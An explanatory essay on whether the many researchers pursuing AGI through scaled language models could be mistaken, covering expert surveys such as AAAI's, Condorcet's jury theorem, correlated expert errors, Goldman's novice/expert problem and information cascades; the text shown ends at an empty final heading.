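# Could thousands of AI researchers be on the wrong path? Expert consensus and individual confidence

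## What it means to say that AI research is on the wrong path

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with building machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating, planning or proving theorems. Some researchers have the larger aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The best-known companies with that aim, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some critics, including several eminent researchers, think that this approach cannot reach AGI and that thousands of people are on the wrong path.

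The critics may be right, but anyone who sides with them, particularly someone outside the field, needs to explain how so many trained researchers could be mistaken, or show that those researchers never held the belief in question. Either way, it matters exactly what the critics claim, and "wrong path" can refer to several largely unrelated claims.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. An automatic procedure adjusts these strengths, which researchers call parameters, until the network's outputs fit the examples in its training data, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. By 1971, the field had switched to a rival approach, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article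 on the AI news site Transformer.

That rival, symbolic AI, represents knowledge explicitly, as facts and rules from which the machine draws conclusions. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a diagnostic program as hundreds of if-then rules, so the program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Most of today's models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Scaling means improving such a system by adding computing power, data and parameters without changing the method.

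AGI is the least clearly defined of these terms. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* defines it by contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems that do well at one task, such as translation, but cannot apply what they have learned to another. According to the same entry, there is no agreed test for whether a system has achieved AGI.

In philosophy, a credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Someone who believes that scaling will not produce AGI might have a credence of 60% or 99% in that claim, and would need much more evidence to justify the higher figure.

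### Four claims under one phrase

A person who says that AI research is on the wrong path may mean any of these:

1. The main method can never reach the goal, however much anyone improves it.
2. The main method cannot reach the goal without some new idea.
3. Another method would reach the goal sooner.
4. The goal is further off than people say.

Strictly, to say that AI research is on the wrong path is to say that its method cannot produce general intelligence, or cannot do so without a new idea. Complaints about the speed of progress or about predicted dates are weaker claims, though people often make them at the same time. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, makes a related distinction between whether scaling will continue to deliver gains and whether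 those gains will ever be enough for general intelligence. The gains could continue for years and still fall short.

An argument that a method can *never* reach AGI might start from embodiment, the idea that intelligence needs a body acting in a real environment. AAAI (2025), *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report on the state of the field by 24 experienced researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, has a chapter on this. The chapter includes the argument that an agent which only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act in the world, because the common sense it lacks comes only from interaction. If that is right, training on text alone has a limit that greater scale cannot remove. That would not mean AGI is far off, since the same chapter describes good work on adapting language models to write plans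 for robots and reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied agents that perform at human level. It also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning how causes work, which weakens the argument as a proof of impossibility.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how long the wait would be if LLMs needed a new idea as large as the transformer. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The essay's figures match the simplest form of the rule, in which the probability that the next such idea takes more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last one. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median wait is nine more, and there is a one-in-four chance that it is three or less (9/12 = 3/4). For an idea as large as deep learning,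 which the essay dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance that it is about five or less. This is a crude way to forecast, since it rests on a single interval, and the essay assumes that laboratories could quickly apply their existing computers to the new idea. Even without the forecast, showing that an idea is missing does not show that it will take long to find.

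One example of the claim that *another method would be faster* comes from François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, a competition built on reasoning puzzles. He has said that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, treats the remark as a criticism of the industry's devotion to LLMs. Even if Chollet is right about the delay, LLMs might still lead to AGI, only later than another method would have. The claim is hard to check because it depends on how far the neglected methods would have come with the same money and talent.

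People switch between these claims without noticing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he would bet that there is another architecture yet to be found that is as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over their predecessors. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, presents this as a concession that scaling will not get to AGI. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman speaks only of a gain, and he could expect a better architecture while still thinking that the current one would be enough to reach AGI.

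Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, complains in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that for a quarter of a century he has heard that the problems would go away next year with a little more data. Missed deadlines are a good reason to distrust the next deadline, but a much weaker reason to think the method will fail, since late projects sometimes finish. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale, and one can accept the direction while thinking the advertised speed absurd. People can also forecast that AGI will arrive late without having any particular view of transformers, and the panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes economists and people chosen for their forecasting record.

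### Effort is not a vote

Many AI researchers have made no claim that a critic of the field's direction would dispute. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) looked for people to survey and found 165,226 different authors behind 43,325 articles posted on a preprint server under four AI-related headings between January 2020 and February 2024. It seems unlikely that so many people are wrong, which makes the critics look presumptuous, but the list includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study the technology.

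A researcher trying to improve a translation system might use a neural network because it translates better than the alternatives. Her paper reports a gain in translation quality and makes no claim about AGI. If somebody proved that neural networks could never reach AGI, her result would stand and she would have no reason to change her method. Her choice is therefore evidence that neural networks work well for translation, not that they can lead to AGI.

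Most researchers do not seem to be aiming for AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an AAAI survey of its community in which 77% of respondents prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritised pursuing AGI directly. Researchers can also work in the field without approving of its direction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems.

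The work researchers choose is some evidence of what they believe. A researcher who joins a laboratory to build AGI, and who could easily work elsewhere, presumably thinks the laboratory's method has a chance. That chance could be small, since a credence of 10% could justify a career if the prize is large enough. By contrast, Transformer describes a handful of scaling sceptics who left frontier companies to work on alternatives, though it also reports that scaling shows little sign of failing.

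### The AAAI survey on scaling

AAAI surveyed researchers about their beliefs as part of its panel's work, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics. The survey drew 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%. Just over half of the respondents were in North America, and about a fifth each were in Asia and Europe.

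According to the passage that O'Donovan and colleagues quote, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The panel took these answers to suggest doubt about whether current machine-learning paradigms are enough for general intelligence.

So a critic who said in 2025 that scaling would not produce AGI agreed with about three in four respondents to the AAAI survey. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the news agency AFP that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, and Fortune (2025), which carried the story, noted that a majority of academics appeared to share his view. AAAI also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% said half or more. That is roughly the position of critics who want to combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

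These percentages may not represent the whole field, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodiment, and the embodiment chapter includes a warning about self-selection. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, a small sample of a very large field. Most of them would be academics interested enough in AGI to volunteer a view.

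A separate survey gives it some support. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with machine-learning training or publications whether "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", and 27% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, but there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme. Field gave respondents a demanding definition of AGI, as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

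Researchers can doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still expect AGI to be built. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in summer 2024. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The two samples differ, but one person could hold both majority opinions if she expected somebody to find the missing idea.

Press reports of the AAAI result blurred most of this. Gizmodo reported that hundreds of researchers said the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models. Its headline also came close to claiming that the method can never succeed, although the researchers had judged only that scaling would probably not be enough.

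### Whom the critic opposes

The disagreement is sharpest with the heads of a few companies. In early 2025 Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune observed that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. This financial interest is a reason to discount the predictions somewhat, and the same reason applies equally to the claims of a critic who has raised money for a rival method.

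Field's industry respondents were, if anything, slightly more doubtful than the academics, which suggests that the split is not simply between universities and industry. This is at most a hint, because he had only about eighteen industry respondents and did not single out staff at the leading laboratories. Those staff's private beliefs are harder to establish than their employers' public statements.

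People can invest in AI, as they can work on it, without believing that current methods will lead to AGI. A data centre can earn back its cost from customers who want help with programming or correspondence, whether or not AGI ever arrives. So although TechSpot contrasted the billions going into data centres with the researchers' doubts, the critic disagrees with investors only where their returns depend on AGI.

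### What the question left open

The AAAI question defines neither of its main terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that popular use of "AGI" creates an illusion of shared understanding where opinions differ vastly. Even a definition such as "AI that can match humans at most tasks" leaves room for argument over which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out. According to R&D World, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars; he gave such agents no chance of building a company like his own. Current approaches have already succeeded by that standard, but they have a good deal further to go by Field's. Some agreement is possible,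 since both Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put their names to the definition that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), several months after the AAAI report.

The meaning of "current AI approaches" can vary just as much. To one respondent it might mean feeding more text to a bigger network. Those who expect current methods to suffice usually have something broader in mind, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes their position as including tool use, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning. It is unclear whether these are part of scaling or new ideas added to it. If a system reaches AGI with the help of some further training technique, the laboratories will say that their approach worked, the critics will say that scaling alone did not, and both could be right. The question also set no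 time limit, and "current" meant the methods of early 2025 at the latest.

Finally, 76% is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would succeed, not the probability that it will fail. A respondent who ticked "unlikely" may have given scaling a 5% chance or a 35% chance, and the published figure does not distinguish between them. A critic who is 99% sure that scaling will fail can therefore cite the majority only for the view that success is improbable, and needs other evidence for being that confident.

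## How much evidence the agreement of many experts provides

The majority opinion among experts is usually better evidence than a single expert's opinion. How much better depends on how often each expert is right and whether they tend to be wrong at the same time. The mathematics of this goes back to the eighteenth century and applies equally whether the majority trusts scaling or doubts it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

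In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. He also assumed independence, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

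The larger a group is, the more its majority vote amplifies even a slight tendency among its members to be right or wrong. If 101 people vote and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 such voters it is right less than 0.1% of the time.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that a secret ballot does not ensure it. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but they may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Any of these can mislead many people at once, so if one voter is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

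Later versions of the theorem allow for this by letting a voter's accuracy vary with the circumstances. It is high when the shared evidence points towards the truth and below one half when the evidence misleads. As the group grows, its reliability approaches a ceiling, which is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If the evidence available to a field misleads it on one question in five and otherwise guides it correctly, the majority will get one question in five wrong even with an unlimited number of members. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase, "the group cannot beat the facts". So if today's language models look more like a route to AGI than they are, or less like one, polling more people who have all studied the same models will not reveal it.

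### The effective number of independent experts

It is possible to put a number on the loss. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate some quantity, that every estimate has an error of variance σ², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

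The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent experts:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this kind of equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, paying particular attention to normally distributed errors. They found that dependent sources provide as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall off very quickly. Or, as the title of a later paper on their result asks, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991)

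A large survey of AI researchers can draw about 2,778 responses. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.01, the whole group counts for about 97 independent experts. At a correlation of 0.1 it counts for about 10, and at 0.3 for about 3.3. These correlations would be hard to notice in conversation, since two people whose errors correlate at 0.1 will seem to disagree freely.

For large groups the formula gives roughly 1/ρ, so the size of the group hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred experts count for 9.2 independent experts. The 165,226 authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues found would count for 10.0, even if every one of them had a view about AGI. The agreement of thousands of researchers is therefore not much stronger evidence than the agreement of a hundred, and the small number of respondents is not enough reason to dismiss the AAAI survey of scaling.

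An expert of a different kind adds far more evidence than another of the same kind. If a second research tradition had only a hundred people, and their errors correlated at 0.3 with each other but not at all with those of the original 2,778, it would add another 3.3 effective experts, about as many as the entire larger group.

The formula's weak point is ρ, the correlation between experts. According to *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, the combined result is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources, and a single poll isn't enough to estimate it. That would require many questions that the same experts had answered and whose correct answers were now known. The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair of experts, whereas real fields have schools and factions. It is better for showing how quickly additional experts stop adding much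 evidence than for calculating how much evidence a particular consensus provides.

### From a head count to a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far evidence should move a reader's prior opinion. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

To get a likelihood ratio from the effective number of experts, we need a model of how experts form their views. A simple one supposes that each expert ends up with an overall impression of the claim, which we can represent as a number. The impressions average +*d*/2 if the claim is true and −*d*/2 if it is false, with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation 1 around the average, and the noise has a correlation of ρ between experts. An expert endorses the claim if her impression is above zero. The quantity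 *d* measures how well a single expert can tell a true claim from a false one: it is about 0.51 for experts who are right 60% of the time and 1.68 for those who are right 80% of the time. If the experts' average impression falls where one would expect it to fall for a true claim, the likelihood ratio is

exp(*n*_eff × *d*²/2).

For 2,778 experts this gives the following:

| Correlation of errors | Effective experts | Likelihood ratio, each right 60% of the time | Likelihood ratio, each right 80% of the time |
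|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97 | about 240,000 | above 10⁵⁰ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.6 | above 1 million |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | about 112 |

A reader might start with a credence of 10% in the experts' view. If the experts are right 60% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.3, their agreement should raise her credence only to about 15%. If they are right 80% of the time, it should raise it to about 93%, even with the same correlation. Shared error alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring a consensus, because even three or four independent judges are worth listening to if they are good at the question.

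The largest values in the table are not credible as they stand. Long before a likelihood ratio reaches a million, everything in the formula matters less than the chance that the experts understood the question differently or that the model has the wrong correlation.

The size of the majority matters too. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the bottom row is for a majority of about 62%, which is typical for such experts. If 95% of them agreed, the ratio would be about 10, but agreement that wide should make us doubt the assumptions. If experts are right 60% of the time and their errors are correlated at 0.1, 95% of them would agree on the correct answer less than once in 10,000 questions. When weak judges are nearly unanimous, it is more likely that they are either more accurate or less independent than we assumed. Greater accuracy would make their agreement stronger evidence, while less independence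 would make it weaker.

When researchers share what they know, their opinions converge, which raises the correlation between them. Each researcher also has more information, which should make her more accurate. Whether the field's conclusion becomes better evidence depends on which effect is larger, and convergence alone doesn't show that.

### How a novice can choose between experts

These calculations need estimates of how accurate the experts are and how much their opinions depend on one another, which an outsider rarely has. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other and she cannot judge the matter herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for her to try, because the experts' training gives them a significant advantage. She is left to judge the experts rather than their arguments.

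*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other ratings by qualified people, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The novice can learn something from the arguments without following them. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves some unanswered, although a polished debater can give the same impression.

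Agreement is where Goldman is most sceptical. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, and the likelihood ratio shows why. Call the claim *H* and the two experts *X* and *Y*. The evidence from both believing *H* is

When expert *X* believes a hypothesis *H* and expert *Y* agrees with *X*, the strength of their combined evidence for *H* is the product of two likelihood ratios: [P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is false)] × [P(*Y* agrees with *X*, if *H* is true) / P(*Y* agrees with *X*, if *H* is false)].

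If *Y* always repeats *X*, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and the bracket has no effect. The same is true if *Y* agrees with *X* 80% of the time whether or not *H* is true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. *Y* adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong. This could be because she ran her own experiment, or because she checked *X*'s reasons and found no flaw. A researcher who hears that larger models do better is therefore an additional witness if she then trains some herself, but not if she only repeats the news.

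Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can fail, for example, when people choose whom to follow. Suppose that twenty students each choose between two rival scientists, independently and with a 60% chance of picking the one who is right, and then repeat that scientist's opinions. Twelve pick one and eight the other. Each choice carries a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the four extra followers favour the more popular scientist by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. Followers who can tell good opinions from bad therefore provide evidence, even if they never check any results.

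Goldman's calculation is still correct for a follower who would have followed *X* no matter what. The reply changes the question about followers to how they came to follow. The reply supports the AI consensus to the extent that researchers moved to neural networks because they recognised better work, and much less if they moved for the jobs.

Goldman accepts that numbers may settle which side a novice should believe when nearly all the other experts agree and each has some reliability and independence. He thinks a modest majority is not enough, because a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. He would not advise a novice to change sides if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists.

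Interests are often easier for the novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A whole discipline can also be biased, for instance if its members habitually overstate their results to attract funding, and then the testimony of colleagues provides no check.

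He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She cannot predict an eclipse, but she can see whether the astronomer's prediction was right. After several correct predictions, she can trust the astronomer about future eclipses and, to some extent, trust the people the astronomer has trained. This method requires predictions that can already be checked, so it is more useful for judging what AI researchers say about next year's systems than what they say about AGI.

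### When knowledge explains a consensus

Another approach is to ask why the experts agree. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* proposes that we may infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The other possible explanations are that the experts were lucky, that something systematically misled them, or that they had reasons to agree unrelated to the truth.

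Miller gives the example of a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about safe doses but presented a united front. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. They would probably have issued a joint statement whatever the truth about the doses.

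According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions are met: the parties share standards of evidence and basic concepts, varied lines of evidence support the view and seem to agree with each other, and the people who hold it are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. None requires unanimity, and Miller counts the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus despite a few dissenting scientists.

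The claim that larger language models predict text better than smaller ones seems to meet these conditions well. Researchers mean the same thing by it, and competing groups can check it on different data. The claim that scaling will lead to AGI and the claim that it won't both do badly on the first condition, because the parties do not share a definition of AGI. Miller also distinguishes accepting a theory from believing it. Some eighteenth-century scientists used caloric, an invisible fluid that supposedly carried heat, in their work without believing it existed. A researcher can likewise assume in her daily work that scaling will continue to improve models, without having a firm opinion about where it will lead.

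Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, proposes that we may treat a scientific claim as established when about 95% of a large and diverse scientific community agrees with it. The diversity requirement is important because without it, 95% agreement could be one opinion repeated many times. The threshold is high for both sides of the argument about AI, and the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI fall well short of it.

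Applying the test requires knowing what scientists think. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of one way to find out. A coordinator at each participating institution emailed its scientists and asked them to respond to a single statement on a five-point scale, which takes about ten seconds. In June 2023 the organisers, 30 philosophers and social scientists, invited 20,085 scientists to take part. Vickers and colleagues report a high response rate and a low opt-out rate as their main result, and conclude that a global network could repeat such surveys more or less indefinitely. By January 2025 the network had grown from 30 institutions to 80, with about 50,000 researchers, but it had not yet found permanent funding (Linköping University, 2025).

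A survey of this kind avoids part of the problem with the 1956 report, because scientists answer individually instead of negotiating a common text. It also reduces the self-selection that affects surveys with low response rates, but it cannot make the errors of 50,000 people independent.

### Which questions experts can learn to answer

In the likelihood-ratio calculation, each expert's accuracy mattered more than the number of experts. Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making develops only under conditions that can be specified.

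In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when we can trust an expert's intuition. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career showing how expert intuition fails, while Klein had spent his studying experts who get things right, such as fire commanders. But they mostly agreed. Both concluded that we can trust an expert's intuition if the environment has regular patterns that help predict what will happen, and if the expert has practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

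Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because sick infants give early signs and the nurses had seen many such infants. Stock-pickers don't meet both conditions, because the market price already reflects any public information that would help. Kahneman and Klein say the same of long-term political forecasting, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

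They add that the same person can be skilled at one task and have no skill at a related one, and may not know which is which. A financial analyst might judge well whether a firm will sell its products but badly whether its shares are underpriced. Confidence is a poor guide to skill because it often reflects how well the pieces of a story fit together more than how good the evidence is.

An AI researcher who predicts that a training method will work can try it on a small model and often see within days whether it helps. Over several years she may do this hundreds of times, and methods that help in one model often help in similar ones. Her judgement therefore has a good chance of being skilled, at least for models similar to those she has trained. The main danger is misleading feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of typhoid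 came true because he infected patients by examining their tongues without washing his hands. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, a useless method can also look successful, and the researcher will become more confident in a false conclusion.

The prediction that *AGI will come by a given date* is different because nobody has seen AGI arrive even once, so nobody has learned the signs. A forecast for 2040 cannot be decisively checked until 2040, and the outcome depends on inventions, investment and politics as well as on the models. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a researcher's intuition about the date deserves little more trust than that of any other well-informed person, even if her intuition about training methods is excellent. Collecting thousands of these intuitions does not help much, because if each is nearly unrelated to the truth, *d* is close to zero and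 the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 unless the effective number of experts is very large.

This applies to intuition, but a forecaster can use explicit calculation instead. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage where the clues are weak, because they use the clues consistently, though even the formulas are often wrong in such cases. So a date explicitly extrapolated from a trend might deserve more weight than a hunch, if the trend is relevant to AGI and lasts long enough.

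A critic who predicts that language models will never reach AGI is in no better position than a forecaster who gives a date. She also has no past cases to learn from, and her prediction provides even less feedback than one for 2040. If she instead predicts that next year's models will still fail at a particular task, she and everyone else can find out within a year whether she was right.

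## How a whole field can settle on a poor approach

Thousands of experts whose errors are correlated may provide no more evidence than ten independent experts. Errors become correlated when researchers copy each other's choices, give up on an alternative too early, or depend on the same equipment and funding. Intelligent, honest people can go wrong in all these ways, although something also counteracts each of them.

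### Information cascades

Suppose researchers choose one after another between two methods, A and B, without knowing that A is better. Each has run a private test with a 70% chance of pointing to A. Each can see which methods earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes this kind of sequential choice.

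The first researcher follows her own test, so the second can infer its result from her choice. If his test agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin. Both can end up choosing B in two ways. Both tests may be wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Or the first test may be wrong and the second right, and the coin may land on B, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105. The total probability is 0.195.

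The third researcher sees two people using B. By the same arithmetic, the probability of this is 0.595 if B is better and 0.195 if A is better, so it favours B by about 3.1 to 1. Her own test can favour A by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. She should therefore choose B whatever her test shows, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. They are in an information cascade, in which each person does best to ignore their own information and follow the others.

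If the first two researchers make different choices, which has a probability of 0.21, the third is in the same position as the first. The long-run probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or about 25%. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others helps only slightly. If the researchers could see each other's test results, the approach favoured by most of just 101 results would be the better one more than 99.99% of the time. But when a thousand people choose B in a cascade, the odds that B is better are still only about 3 to 1.

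A cascade is easy to break, because everyone in it knows how little evidence started it. If somebody publishes one more test, as reliable as the others, and it favours A, the next researcher whose own test also favours A should switch to A. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the theory, also describes how a well-informed leader can do harm. If everyone knows that the first researcher's test is right 71% of the time, the second should follow her instead of tossing a coin, and so should all the rest. The group will then be right 71% of the time instead of 75%.

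Overconfidence can also help a field. Suppose the second researcher overrates his own test and always follows it, and the others know this. He loses nothing, because when the first two tests conflict, either choice is equally likely to be right. But the third researcher can now infer both earlier test results from the choices, and the long-run probability of a correct cascade rises from 75% to about 81%. A field may therefore benefit from a few stubborn people, even if their stubbornness isn't evidence that they are right.

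People form cascades in experiments. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid participants to guess which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each participant saw a private draw and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where it was rational to follow the others. Hung and Plott, in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added versions that rewarded correct majorities or conformity. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), a newer experimental paper, cites their work as evidence that cascades persist when the rewards change.

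But participants copy less than the theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than rational updating did. According to *Learning Through Imitation*, a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker found that people follow their own information more often than is good for them. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting information cascades*, ran long sequences of choices and found that cascades soon collapsed and formed again, and that a reversal usually led to the correct answer.

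Given these results, copying alone is unlikely to keep a field on the wrong method for decades. But changing one's mind is much easier for a participant in a laboratory experiment than for a researcher who has spent ten years learning a method.

If AI research were in a cascade, researchers' private opinions would often conflict with their choice of method. There is some sign of this. Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 76.9% rated combining learning with older reasoning techniques as very important, yet formal reasoning is, according to the same chapter, much less in vogue than generative AI. Three in four respondents also doubted that scaling would produce AGI. But the same pattern would appear if researchers used language models because they work well for the task at hand. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking researchers whether they chose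 their method because of their own results or because others were using it.

### When everyone sees the same results

AI researchers publish papers and often code, so they rarely need to guess at each other's results. This should prevent many cascades, but perhaps not all. *Taking the Road Less Travelled* presents a model in which people can discuss their reasons and how past choices turned out, yet still often converge on poor decisions. This is partly because nobody learns much about an option that nobody is trying. Cascades in this model do break up spontaneously, and they are generally not certain to last forever.

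The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a similar problem in models published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, scientists choose repeatedly between an established method with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate is unknown. Each uses the method she thinks is better and learns from her own results and those of her contacts. If the new method is better but has unlucky early results that everyone hears about, everyone gives it up, and no further results arrive to correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections settled on the better method more often, though they took longer.

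Suppose, for example, that the established method works half the time and the new one 60% of the time, and that scientists drop the new method if fewer than half of its trials succeed. If they pool 20 trials, there is a 12.8% chance that they all drop it. If two separate groups run ten trials each, each group has a 16.6% chance of dropping it, but there is only a 2.8% chance that both do. If only one group drops it, the other can eventually convince them to return to the better method. However, separating the groups can delay agreement, because there is about a 30% chance that at least one goes back to the worse method.

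Later work suggested that the effect was much less general. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran Zollman's models over a wider range of settings and found the effect in only a small part of that range. Learning was especially hard there because there were few scientists, each ran few trials, and the two methods differed little in quality. Free communication did not cause this harm on easier problems.

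AI research probably falls on both sides of this line. Thousands of people can cheaply test a new training method on a small model, so a good one is unlikely to disappear after a few unlucky results. But few teams could afford even one test of a rival to language models at the size of the largest ones. The field could therefore drop a method whose advantage appears only at great scale. Researchers could check how often this happens by retesting a random sample of abandoned methods on today's computers. If hardly any improved more than expected, premature abandonment would explain little of language models' dominance.

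Research groups are also becoming less separate. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks the publications of researchers in natural language processing, the subfield of AI that deals with human language. From 2015 to 2020, about 80% of their papers appeared at the subfield's own conferences, but by 2025 the share had fallen to 63%. The share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31% between 2015 and 2025. People who publish in the same place are more likely to hear about the same successes and failures, though they do not necessarily think alike.

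### Why some researchers should work on unlikely methods

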